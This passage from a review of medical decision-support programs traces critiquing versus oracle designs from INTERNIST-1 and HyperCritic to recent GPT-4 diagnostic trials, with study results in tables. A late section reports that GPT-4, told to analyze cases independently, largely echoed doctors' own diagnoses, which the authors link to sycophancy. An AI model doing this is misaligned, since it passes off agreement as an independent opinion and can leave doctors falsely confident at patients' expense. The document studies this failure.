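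The order of events makes a commercial motive less likely. Randolph Miller dates the change of philosophy to 1984 and 1985, and recalls that the team was giving away copies of QMR before anyone had thought of selling it. Miller and his coauthor were also criticizing their own earlier work, which people seldom do without reason, so their account of why INTERNIST-1 was tiresome to use is about as reliable as such testimony can be.

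Their explanation for the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs is less well supported. INTERNIST-1 was slow, few people could get an account, and it lacked a quarter or more of the major diagnoses in its field. Those faults would have kept doctors away from a critiquing system too. QMR ran on an office computer, took a few seconds to a few minutes, and gave the doctor control. Because these things all changed at once, QMR's reception could not show how much the doctor's control mattered. Testing that would require a comparison with a fast oracle program on the same computer.

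QMR's later history does not settle the matter in the authors' favor.

### What became of QMR

Before QMR went on sale, the team taught it to doctors in three-half-day tutorials at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. The doctors expected some functions that QMR lacked and did not anticipate others that it had. The team found that even very capable doctors would not use the program productively after a one-hour lecture and demonstration. They had to enter their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

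First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought Masarie's company a year or two after its founding. Sales of the program eventually faltered, and by 2010 it was off the market. Randolph Miller hypothesizes that its buyers received too little training to keep using it.

That may be correct, but doctors need training partly because of the toolkit design. An oracle leads the user through a series of questions, whereas a toolkit requires the doctor to remember which tools exist and recognize when each would help. If doctors' reluctance counts against the oracle model, it should also count against the toolkit.

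Other diagnostic programs kept the older pattern. DXplain, a program from Massachusetts General Hospital that dates from 1986, takes in findings and returns a ranked list of diseases. *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records*, a 2018 review, describes it as still widely used in American hospitals. Isabel, a later program, also suggests diagnoses for the doctor to consider. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system on the reduction of diagnostic errors*, 76 doctors and students who consulted Isabel added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5 percent).

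These programs list possible diagnoses and let the doctor choose, so they fit the oracle model less closely than INTERNIST-1, which stated a conclusion. But the doctor still supplies the findings and waits for the answer. DXplain may also have survived more because of the hospital that supports it than because of its design.

In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994), Randolph Miller conceded that no single diagnostic program was in widespread use, but wrote that diagnostic programs in general, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. According to the 2002 presentation, the only diagnostic programs in wide use were small ones that interpreted electrocardiograms, blood gas measurements and lung function tests.

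Those programs are also oracles, but unlike INTERNIST-1, they use a limited set of measurements, so nobody has to translate a patient's whole story into a special vocabulary. Their success suggests that doctors objected less to getting an answer from a machine than to the work of describing the case to it.

Randolph Miller's next system, WizOrder, which he helped to develop at Vanderbilt University, reflected a similar lesson. Doctors and other staff used it to enter orders for patients, and it could offer guidelines and drug safeguards as they ordered a treatment, without a separate consultation. By 2002 the staff used it for 625 of the hospital's 650 beds and entered more than 12,000 orders a day.

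## What physicians said: surveys and panel reviews

Randolph Miller and Masarie drew largely on their own experience when they blamed the oracle model for doctors' reluctance. Some other researchers asked doctors what they wanted from a program, and others had doctors grade advice.

For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe sent a questionnaire to doctors who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 85 returned it. They also sent it to 149 randomly chosen doctors from Stanford's faculty and the surrounding community, and 61 replied. Of the 146 doctors who responded, 46 percent had no experience with computers.

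The questionnaire listed eight real or imagined uses of computers, from medical records to substituting for doctors in underserved areas, and asked which were acceptable. It also had 17 statements about how consultation programs would affect medicine and 15 about what such programs should be able to do. The doctors responded to each statement on a five-point scale. Teach and Shortliffe converted the answers to ratings from −2 to +2, where a positive rating on the last list meant that an ability was important. These are nine of the 15:

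| What a consultation program should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to the doctor | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
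| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The doctors wanted a program that could give its reasons, though they did not insist that it always be right. They also cared less about effort than might be expected from the history of INTERNIST-1: "little effort" came ninth among the 15 abilities. Doctors who had never used such a program may not have known how much work it would be.

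### Did the doctors reject programs that dictate?

Teach and Shortliffe wrote that physicians would clearly reject a system that "dogmatically offers advice", even if its diagnoses and treatment plans were very good. This is their interpretation rather than survey evidence against the oracle model, because none of the 32 statements about programs' effects and abilities covered whether doctors would rather receive a recommendation or a comment on their own plan.

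In their answers, doctors were more willing to accept applications that helped them in their work than ones that automated tasks they had traditionally done themselves, and they did not want a program to set the standard of practice. But an oracle can also help doctors, and it can explain its advice, as MYCIN was designed to do. Doctors' demand for reasons is therefore an argument against unexplained advice, whether a program gives it before or after the doctor has made a plan.

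Other answers count slightly against the prediction that doctors would resent an oracle. On average, they did not expect consultation programs to threaten their self-image, force them to think like a computer, or waste their time. Opinions on self-image varied widely enough, though, to suggest that perhaps a quarter of the doctors did expect a threat. They thought the most likely effects were more government control of their practice, patients blaming the computer for errors, and higher costs. A critiquing system would not obviously avoid any of these.

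Doctors in medical fields such as internal medicine and pediatrics accepted 6.0 of the eight applications on average, while those in surgical fields accepted 4.4. Teach and Shortliffe counted anesthetists in the surgical group, so Perry Miller may have tried out critiquing on one of the less receptive specialties.

The sample was probably friendlier to computers than doctors in general. More than half of the doctors in it had signed up for a computing course, and those who had not were less optimistic about the effects of consultation programs. Private practitioners were also less optimistic than academics. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged in a footnote that they could not generalize with certainty to the whole country, but they saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

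Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. These doctors' demands had risen from an average of 0.44 to 0.72, apparently because they had learned more about the programs, while their acceptance of computer applications and their expectations had hardly changed.

*Why doctors don't use computers*, which covered practicing doctors, residents and medical students, reported that doctors' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital's computer system. That finding is about computers in general, so it does not show which design doctors would use more. The complaints about ONCOCIN's overrides are fewer, but they are better evidence on that point because they came from doctors who had used the program and objected to something specific.

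Computers of the time could not provide some of the abilities on the 1981 list. Language models can now respond to speech and explain their advice in ordinary language, so they appear to meet the doctors' first demand. However, a fluent explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its advice, and a questionnaire about whether programs should explain themselves cannot distinguish fluent explanations from accurate ones.

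### Which comments do doctors accept?

Grading avoids some of these problems because doctors respond to actual advice instead of an imagined program. In van der Lei's preliminary study, three general practitioners who had not treated the patients also graded the internist's 48 comments on the treatment of high blood pressure.

The three doctors considered 15, 21 and 23 of the comments less than fully relevant. These totals are fairly similar, but the doctors often objected to different comments. Van der Lei called a comment accepted if at least two of the three judged it relevant and the third judged it at least partly relevant. Of the 48 comments, 18 were accepted, four met the corresponding test for rejection, and 26 met neither test.

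The panel accepted 12 of the 17 comments on carrying out a treatment, such as the dose or the side effects to watch for, but only 3 of 13 on the choice of treatment and 3 of 18 on diagnosis. This is a problem for the argument from practice variation, because these doctors also disagreed about criticism of the choices on which competent doctors differ.

In one case, the internist suggested investigating a 48-year-old man with a blood pressure of 190/100 for a narrowed kidney artery. A general practitioner replied that he would do this only if the drugs failed, and the man was responding to them. Both positions are reasonable, and a program would have to adopt one of them or give no advice.

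The panel also dismissed some comments without disagreeing with them. Most of these recommended another test without explaining how the result would affect treatment, and the doctors typically answered that they would treat the patient the same way whatever the result.

### HyperCritic against eight reviewers

The main test of HyperCritic used the records of 243 visits by 20 patients, chosen at random from 183 eligible patients in two Dutch group practices. Van der Lei recruited two internists, three general practitioners from university institutes and three without academic posts. He estimated that the work would take each of them 25 to 35 hours.

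The eight doctors first reviewed the records independently, noting anything inappropriate or missing at each visit. Van der Lei then combined their comments into one list and asked every doctor whether each comment was correct. HyperCritic processed the same records, and the doctors also judged the comments that only the program had made, without knowing their source.

There is no agreed correct treatment against which to check such comments, so van der Lei used the doctors' votes:

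| Doctors who judged the comment correct | Comments in total | Also made by HyperCritic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 260 | 118 (45%) |
| 4 or 5 | 115 | 41 (36%) |
| 1 to 3 | 93 | 10 (11%) |

HyperCritic made fewer than half of the comments that most of the panel endorsed, but it made few that most of the panel rejected, as van der Lei had intended.

HyperCritic alone made 20 of the 118 endorsed comments. In one, it pointed out that the doctor had changed the patient's drugs and then waited too long to check the effect. None of the eight reviewers had mentioned this, but all eight agreed once they saw it. The program could evidently find things that careful readers had overlooked. The example also shows that doctors will agree with comments they didn't think to make themselves, so a panel's approval is a fairly easy test to pass.

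Most of the 142 endorsed comments that HyperCritic did not make were outside its scope. Of the 139 endorsed comments on diagnosis, it missed 93. Eighty of these were of a type that van der Lei had deliberately excluded, and another five depended on notes in free text. In six cases a threshold in the program was set too high to produce the comment, and in two its knowledge base had a gap. One patient, for instance, had recently suffered a severe blow to the head, which can raise blood pressure temporarily, and HyperCritic had no information about this cause. Its designers had also forgotten to include rules for monitoring patients who had stopped taking their drugs.

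To compare HyperCritic with individual doctors, van der Lei removed the comments that were outside its field or depended on free text. He then treated the program as a ninth reviewer, counting each comment it had made as a vote that the comment was correct and each one it had not made as a vote against. The majority of the nine decided which comments were correct. Each reviewer's *index of merit* is the share of correct comments they approved, plus the share of incorrect ones they rejected, minus 1. A reviewer who approves everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

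| Reviewer | Correct comments approved | Incorrect comments rejected | Index of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCritic | 74% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Highest-scoring doctor | 86% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Lowest-scoring doctor | 94% | 36% | 0.30 |

Van der Lei, Musen and colleagues (1991) concluded in *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension* that automated review compares favorably with review by physicians, at least in the program's own field. Restricting the comparison to that field excluded at least 85 comments that six or more doctors had endorsed, and a patient's treatment can go wrong in those respects too.

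The doctors did not agree much with one another either. Van der Lei measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of comments on which two reviewers gave the same verdict, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if they had voted independently. If two reviewers each approved 70 percent of the comments, they would agree on 58 percent by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). The overall kappa in this study was 0.20, which in that example means agreeing on about 66 percent. HyperCritic's kappa with the others was 0.25, higher than any doctor's. When van der Lei removed the least typical reviewers one by one, the last three left were the program, an internist and an academic general practitioner, with a kappa of 0.45.

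A program that agrees with doctors slightly better than they agree with each other is a real achievement, but the credit belongs to its knowledge base rather than to critiquing. MYCIN, an oracle, had done about as well in a similar test. Eight specialists rated its treatments for meningitis acceptable in 65 percent of cases, compared with 43 to 63 percent for treatments that other doctors suggested. Neither panel compared a critique with a recommendation for the same patient, so their results don't show which is the better way to give advice.

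### Fourteen more graders

The Rotterdam group then asked 14 general practitioners to grade the comments on the same 243 visits, using a five-point scale from relevant to erroneous or harmful. This is closer to how a doctor would judge unsolicited advice, because a correct comment may still not be worth reading.

| Source of the comments | Relevant or somewhat relevant | Erroneous or possibly erroneous |
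|---|---|---|
| HyperCritic | 65% | 16% |
| Human reviewers | 61 to 68% | 15 to 18% |

On average, the general practitioners valued HyperCritic's comments as highly as those of the human reviewers, but individual ratings varied widely. One doctor judged none of the program's comments relevant, while another judged 82 percent relevant.

This disagreement is a problem for anyone installing such a program. The developers could have removed the rejected third of the comments if every doctor had rejected the same ones, but removing every comment that any doctor disliked would leave almost nothing. A program could perhaps adapt to each doctor, but a doctor who finds no comments relevant may be the one whose treatment most needs review, and the doctors' grades cannot show whether this is so.

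If about one in six of the program's comments may be wrong, a doctor has to check each one before acting on it. The same was true of comments from human colleagues, but a colleague does not usually comment on every visit.

### Judging trauma care

TraumAID's developers had panels grade the program's plans and, later, its critiques. In the first test, the judges rejected 4 of the program's plans and 14 of the doctors'. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, however many cases had both plans rejected. The result applies only to nonpregnant adults with penetrating injuries, because the program was limited to those patients (Clarke, Hayward and colleagues, 2002, *Computer‐generated trauma management plans*).

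This evaluation tested the system as an oracle. The developers then needed to get surgeons to pay attention to its plans, so they built TraumaTIQ.

Gertner tested TraumaTIQ on the 97 plans that the doctors had followed and compared its comments with those of three local trauma experts. The program made 48 percent of the comments that only one expert had made, and 70 percent of those that two or three had made. This is encouraging because a criticism that several experts make independently is more likely to identify a real error than one expert's personal view. The seriousness of the errors the program found also helped predict the experts' overall rating of a case.

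Still, the program missed about 30 percent of the criticisms that at least two experts agreed on. These percentages measure only coverage. A program that criticized everything would score 100 percent, so they have to be read together with the number of comments the actual program made that no expert did. The experts were also local, so they may have shared some habits with the Pennsylvania surgeons who helped build the program.

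Gertner, Webber and colleagues (1997), in *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma*, reused comments that the judges had made when they evaluated TraumAID, which saved much of the work and expense of an expert panel. They concluded that a program could produce commentary comparable to that of human experts if someone recorded the information in time. The tests used cases that were already complete, whereas in an emergency room a late entry could make a good comment useless.

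### People in the role of the computer

The Rotterdam group next planned a critiquing program for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. This time they tested the idea before building anything. *AsthmaCritic* (Kuilboer, 2002) reprints the study, which first appeared in 1998. Two lung specialists and two general practitioners took the role of the computer. They read six patients' electronic records, covering 87 visits, and wrote the comments a program might make. The three general practitioners who had supplied the records took the role of users and graded the comments, knowing that people had written them.

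The four reviewers made 74 different comments, a little under one per visit. They agreed with each other more than the HyperCritic panel had. All four endorsed 45 percent of the comments, and at least three endorsed 76 percent. In two cases, a reviewer later disagreed with his own comment.

The users graded each comment on whether they agreed with it and whether it was relevant. The two grades were often similar (the correlation was 0.65), but not for comments on prescriptions. The users disagreed with 51 percent of those but considered only 33 percent irrelevant. They seem to have thought that many of these comments raised a real question but gave the wrong answer. A program might do better to present such comments as questions, though the study did not test this.

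The reviewers could also ask for information missing from the records, and they made 90 requests. About half were for facts about the patient, such as what the doctor had heard when examining the lungs. About a quarter were for the doctor's reasons, such as why a patient had changed to a different inhaler. The users could answer only 64 percent of the requests. When they could not, they usually explained that somebody else had made the decision, most often the doctor on call at night or during a weekend.

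After reading the answers, the reviewers kept 55 of their 74 comments unchanged, revised 8, withdrew 11 and added 15 new ones. Kuilboer and her colleagues considered these changes few and decided to build a program that never asks the doctor for more information.

Their decision is easier to defend than their description of the evidence. The expert reviewers withdrew 11 comments in 87 visits, so a program limited to the record would have made a comment they no longer supported about once every eight visits. It would also have missed the 15 new comments. But a program that asked for everything the reviewers wanted would have interrupted the doctor about once per visit, and more than a third of its questions would have had no answer.

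The study was small, and the users graded the comments long after the visits, when nobody could act on them. Kuilboer later ran a randomized trial of the finished program, AsthmaCritic, to test whether its comments changed how general practitioners monitored and treated their patients.

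## Experiments on when and how advice is given

A panel can judge whether a program's advice is correct, but not whether doctors do better with it. To test that, researchers have given clinicians written or simulated cases and compared their answers with and without a program, or with the advice given at different times. These cases leave out questioning and examining the patient, but researchers can give different clinicians the same ones and score every answer by the same standard.

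### Diagnostic programs with and without a doctor

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on their own. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases of real patients, and the team entered the data into each program using its own vocabulary. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, and no program was best on every measure.

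On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on the programs' lists were relevant, so a doctor reading a list of 20 would find four to seven worth considering. The programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable, but each also suggested about two per case that the experts had missed but then accepted as relevant. Berner and her colleagues concluded that the programs suit physicians who can pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest.

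Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested whether doctors could do that. They recruited 216 people at three American medical centers, with equal numbers of faculty members, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each participant took 9 of 36 difficult cases, wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted either QMR or Iliad, and then wrote a new list. The team lost one participant's data, which left 1,935 consultations:

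| | Correct diagnosis on the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5 to 45.4 percent. Participants recovered about 20 percent of the diagnoses they had missed and dropped about 15 percent of those they had already found, so they lost one correct diagnosis for every two they gained.

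Students gained more than residents and faculty. QMR helped more than Iliad even though it covered fewer diseases (623 versus 920), so the size of the knowledge base was evidently not the most important factor.

Everyone in this experiment committed to an answer before seeing the program's, but neither program then commented on that answer. Participants still gave up 117 correct diagnoses after committing to them. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered each case without a program, so the consultations may not have caused all of the gains and losses.

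### A critic in the blood bank

The closest early test of critiquing itself involved laboratory technologists. Before a transfusion, a blood bank must check whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose antigens (the surface markers that antibodies attack) are known. If the serum does not react with a cell that carries a certain antigen, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody, and continues this way until one antibody or a combination of several remains. This rule can fail because a weak antibody may not react visibly with a cell that carries little of the antigen.

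*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. The group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across the four test cases (p < 0.000005). Unlike the QMR experiment, this one had a proper comparison group, so a second look at the cases cannot explain the difference.

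*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, put online by its publisher decades after the study) compared two ways of using a computer in a separate pilot with 32 certified technologists. In one, the program completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, the technologist did all the work and the program criticized it along the way. Technologists whose program did parts of the analysis made 29 percent more errors.

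The design that did worse resembles the toolkit that Randolph Miller and Masarie recommended in 1990 more than it resembles an oracle. The technologist stayed in control and handed single steps to the program, much as a QMR user could. If control of the session were what mattered, the two designs should have done about equally well. One plausible reason for the difference is that technologists who let the program rule out an antibody may never look at those reactions themselves, so an error can go unnoticed when the antibody is weak and the program's rule does not fit. A technologist who has done the step by hand has seen the reactions and can reject a mistaken comment.

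Blood bank work also suits a critiquing system unusually well. The technologist marks the results on a screen, so the program can follow each step without anyone typing in a plan. Each comment concerns something the technologist has just done, which makes it easy to check. The task normally has a right answer, so practice variation, Perry Miller's main reason for critiquing, is hardly a factor.

### GPT-4 alone and with a doctor

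The first large trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, did not support the common expectation that doctors and AI together should make fewer errors than either alone. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) repeats that expectation, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial. Fifty physicians (26 attendings and 24 residents) had an hour to work on up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4.

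The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it on the same cases.

Either the doctors saw the model's better answers and disregarded them, or they asked questions too narrow to elicit them. The scores are consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies. If doctors disregarded good answers, they need a reason to take them seriously, but if they asked poor questions, the program should analyze the whole case without waiting for a question.

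Other studies had more positive results for doctors with a model, but none showed the pair clearly doing better than the model alone. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), from Google, found that a model helped generalist clinicians list possible diagnoses. In a later trial by Goh's group on patient management, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. It found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

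### Who answers first

The trial closest to the old dispute is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). It cites Perry Miller's ATTENDING paper and Langlotz and Shortliffe's paper on turning a consultation system into a critic as background to its design. The researchers wrote long instructions that made GPT-4 analyze a case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticize each diagnosis either proposed.

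In the winter of 2024–25, 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The investigators randomly assigned 27 of them to see the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, then pasted their answers into the program and decided whether to revise them. Physicians who did not know where each answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

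| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then GPT-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4 first, then doctor | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the program in either order. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This is the best evidence so far that giving the advice first, as an oracle does, can be better, but it comes from one part of the score in a small trial, and Everett and colleagues present their results as exploratory.

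The trial did not compare an oracle with a critic, because doctors in both groups received the model's diagnosis and could read its critique. The critique appeared automatically for doctors who had answered first and on request for the others. The trial also did not include a critic such as ATTENDING, which has no complete plan of its own.

The doctor-first arrangement also had more ways to go wrong. In 10 percent of its cases, the model left out the joint analysis it was told to produce. Six of the 43 doctors did not always follow the procedure. For example, some pasted in the case without their own answers, so the program had nothing to criticize. The investigators rightly counted these cases anyway, because doctors in a busy clinic would skip steps too.

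The 75 percent figure for doctors without the program comes from the doctor-first group's first answers, so this group's improvement, like the one in the QMR experiment, may include the effect of a second look. However, the group's score for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth four points in total, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is a higher ratio of gains to losses than in the QMR experiment, where it was about two to one on a different measure.

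In eight of the 52 cases, the score rose from zero to the full four points. These cases bear on the objection that a critiquing system will refine the details of a plan the doctor should have dropped. A program that also diagnoses the patient can evidently correct a doctor whose first idea was wrong.

Of the first answers, 61 were already perfect and 85 could be improved. The doctors improved 52 of those 85. In some of the other 33 cases, the doctors may have held on to their own first answer, a form of *anchoring*. In others, the program's answer may have been no better.

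Everett and colleagues attribute their gains over Goh's 2024 trial, which used the same cases and scoring, to tailoring the program for collaboration. This is likely, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. But 32 percent of the doctors in Goh's trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in Everett's, so experience may account for some of the difference.

### Gains and losses, case by case

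Advice can change the outcome only when the doctor and the program disagree, which average scores do not show. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) therefore sorts reconsidered diagnoses into four outcomes: the doctor is corrected, is misled, rightly keeps the original answer, or misses a chance to correct it.

The table shows how that might look for 100 patients. Its totals are the average scores from the GPT-4 trial, treated as if they were percentages of patients with a right answer. The split between the rows is invented because the trial did not report one.

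| Doctor's own answer | Program's answer | Patients | Final answer right, program first | Final answer right, doctor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **85** | **82** |

Doctors who see the program's answer first are more likely to adopt it than doctors who answer first, whether it is right or wrong. This leads to right answers for five more patients where the doctors would have been wrong, and wrong answers for two more where they would have been right. Having doctors answer first protects them against a bad program but makes them slower to learn from a good one.

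In this example, the program persuades doctors 25 percentage points more often when it goes first, both when it is wrong (misleading 50 percent instead of 25) and when it is right (correcting 70 percent instead of 45). Because the effect is equal, the better order depends only on which kind of disagreement is more common. Whichever is more accurate working alone, the program or the doctor, is right in more of the disagreements and should go first.

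INTERNIST-1 was somewhat less accurate than the hospital doctors on its test cases. This suggests that the critics of the oracle model were right about the order of advice for the programs they knew, but the same reasoning favors the oracle's order for GPT-4 on written cases. Models have improved a lot since the winter of 2024–25, so there are probably even fewer written cases now in which only the doctor is right.

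The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the patients for whom only the doctor was right were mostly emergencies that the program had classified as minor. The doctor-first order would then be better if each of those patients counted more than two and a half times as much as each of the others. Average scores don't show how serious the mistakes were, and that is hard to find out from six cases.

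### When the advice is wrong

Several experiments have studied wrong advice by making the program wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made up the system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

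| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did almost as well as experts when the suggestions were right. All three groups did far worse when the suggestions were wrong, though experts were about twice as likely as beginners to give the right rating. The difference between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Hospitals would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30 percent of images. But people using a program that is seldom wrong get less practice at catching its errors, and could well be less vigilant.

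*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10 percent cannot increase tenfold. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise accuracy from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

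Radiologists can also give AI advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one measure and 90 percent on another, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they did not rely on it enough. Rajpurkar's team calls this *automation neglect*.

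These results are less contradictory than they look, because in both cases the doctors couldn't tell good advice from bad. A doctor who can't do that will do badly whether they trust the program a lot or a little. Telling the doctors to be more skeptical would have helped with the mammograms but made their performance on the chest X-rays even worse.

Rajpurkar proposed a division of labor instead. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. The program would need a measure of the clinician's certainty, so the clinician would have to form an opinion before seeing the output, as with a critiquing system.

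Dratsch's experiment had no group that rated the mammograms before seeing the suggestion, so it shows how dangerous a wrong oracle is but not whether a critic would be safer. Everett and colleagues cite earlier radiology studies that found anchoring when AI output came before the radiologist's own assessment. The meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked one after the other, but the GPT-4 trial did not test simultaneous review.

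### A program that has read the doctor's answer

Older critiquing systems reached their own answer without using the doctor's opinion, then compared the two. ONCOCIN, for example, would have calculated the same dose whatever the doctor had typed. A language model, however, bases its analysis on all the text it is given, including the doctor's diagnosis.

Everett and colleagues noticed this while reading their transcripts. They had instructed GPT-4 to analyze the case before considering the doctor's answers. To check whether it had, they took 29 cases from each group, matched by patient, and counted how often the model's supposedly independent analysis contained everything the doctors had initially suggested.

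| What overlapped completely | Model had not seen the doctor's answer | Model had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| All three possible diagnoses | 3% (1 of 29) | 48% (14 of 29) |
| All the suggested next steps | 24% (7 of 29) | 52% (15 of 29) |

The cases and the model were the same, so the doctor's text must account for most of the difference. The investigators link this influence to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training on human ratings that reward agreement. As the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates, a doctor's good idea may improve the model's answer, and a bad one may worsen it.

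This undermines the argument that a program provides a separate opinion if it gives its advice after the doctor has made a diagnosis. If the program is given the doctor's diagnosis and repeats it, the doctor may well take the repetition for confirmation. After the trial, 97 percent of the doctors in the doctor-first group agreed that the recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

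In the table of 100 patients, when the doctor went first, only 9 of the 20 doctors whom the program could have corrected ended up with the right answer. Some may have been too attached to their own diagnosis, but in other cases the program may have failed to contradict them. The GPT-4 trial can't distinguish these two causes, so part of the apparent advantage of letting the program go first could come from a defect in how this program handled the doctor's answer.

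A developer could probably fix this defect by running the model on the case alone, saving the result, and only then giving it the doctor's answer to compare. The doctor would still commit to an answer first, and the program's opinion would be independent again. Repeating the comparison with this one change would show how much of the gap remains.

### The work of judging a comment

Advice affects the time a case takes as well as accuracy. In the GPT-4 trial, a case took an average of 631 seconds when the program went first and 688 when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the doctor-first average was 723 seconds, a minute and a half longer than with the program first. That is a modest amount of extra time for an independent opinion on a difficult case, but a lot for a sore throat.

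Doctors spent little of that time questioning the program. A third of those who answered first (14 of 43) typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 3 of 27 in the other group. All 14 still changed their answers after reading the program's analysis. They may have evaluated it well without typing anything, but their transcripts don't show how they checked it.

Checking a program's advice can be easy when the relevant fact is in the case. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had said a patient had a fever when the temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4, and the model corrected itself when told. A claim about how often a rare disease causes a certain symptom is much harder to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help, and they sometimes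 increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

A critique should have an advantage here if Gertner was right that doctors can interpret a short comment on their own plan more easily than a program's complete plan. The blood bank pilot fits this idea, but no experiment described here compared how long doctors take to judge a critique and a recommendation of equal quality.

Written cases also fix the moment at which the doctor commits to an opinion, which real consultations rarely do. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI in medicine measure trust, reliance and performance on tasks that match the AI's training, and so miss other ways a program could help clinicians. It calls for more realistic experiments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a more realistic experiment, a randomized simulation in which an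 AI listened to the conversation and offered suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. It too found signs of overreliance. An early suggestion in a live consultation can change which question the doctor asks next, and after that it is difficult to separate the doctor's own opinion from the program's.

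## Critiquing with real patients: trials and routine use

The first programs that commented on care while doctors were giving it were simpler than ATTENDING. Clement McDonald's group in Indianapolis built CARE, the reminder system that van der Lei later contrasted with HyperCritic. CARE used rules to search a patient's computer record for situations that called for action, such as an overdue vaccination, and printed a reminder for the doctor. In *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (1984), McDonald and colleagues reported a two-year randomized trial with residents in a general medicine clinic. Residents who received the reminders took the suggested action in 49 percent of the situations the program found, compared with 29 percent for residents who did not receive them.

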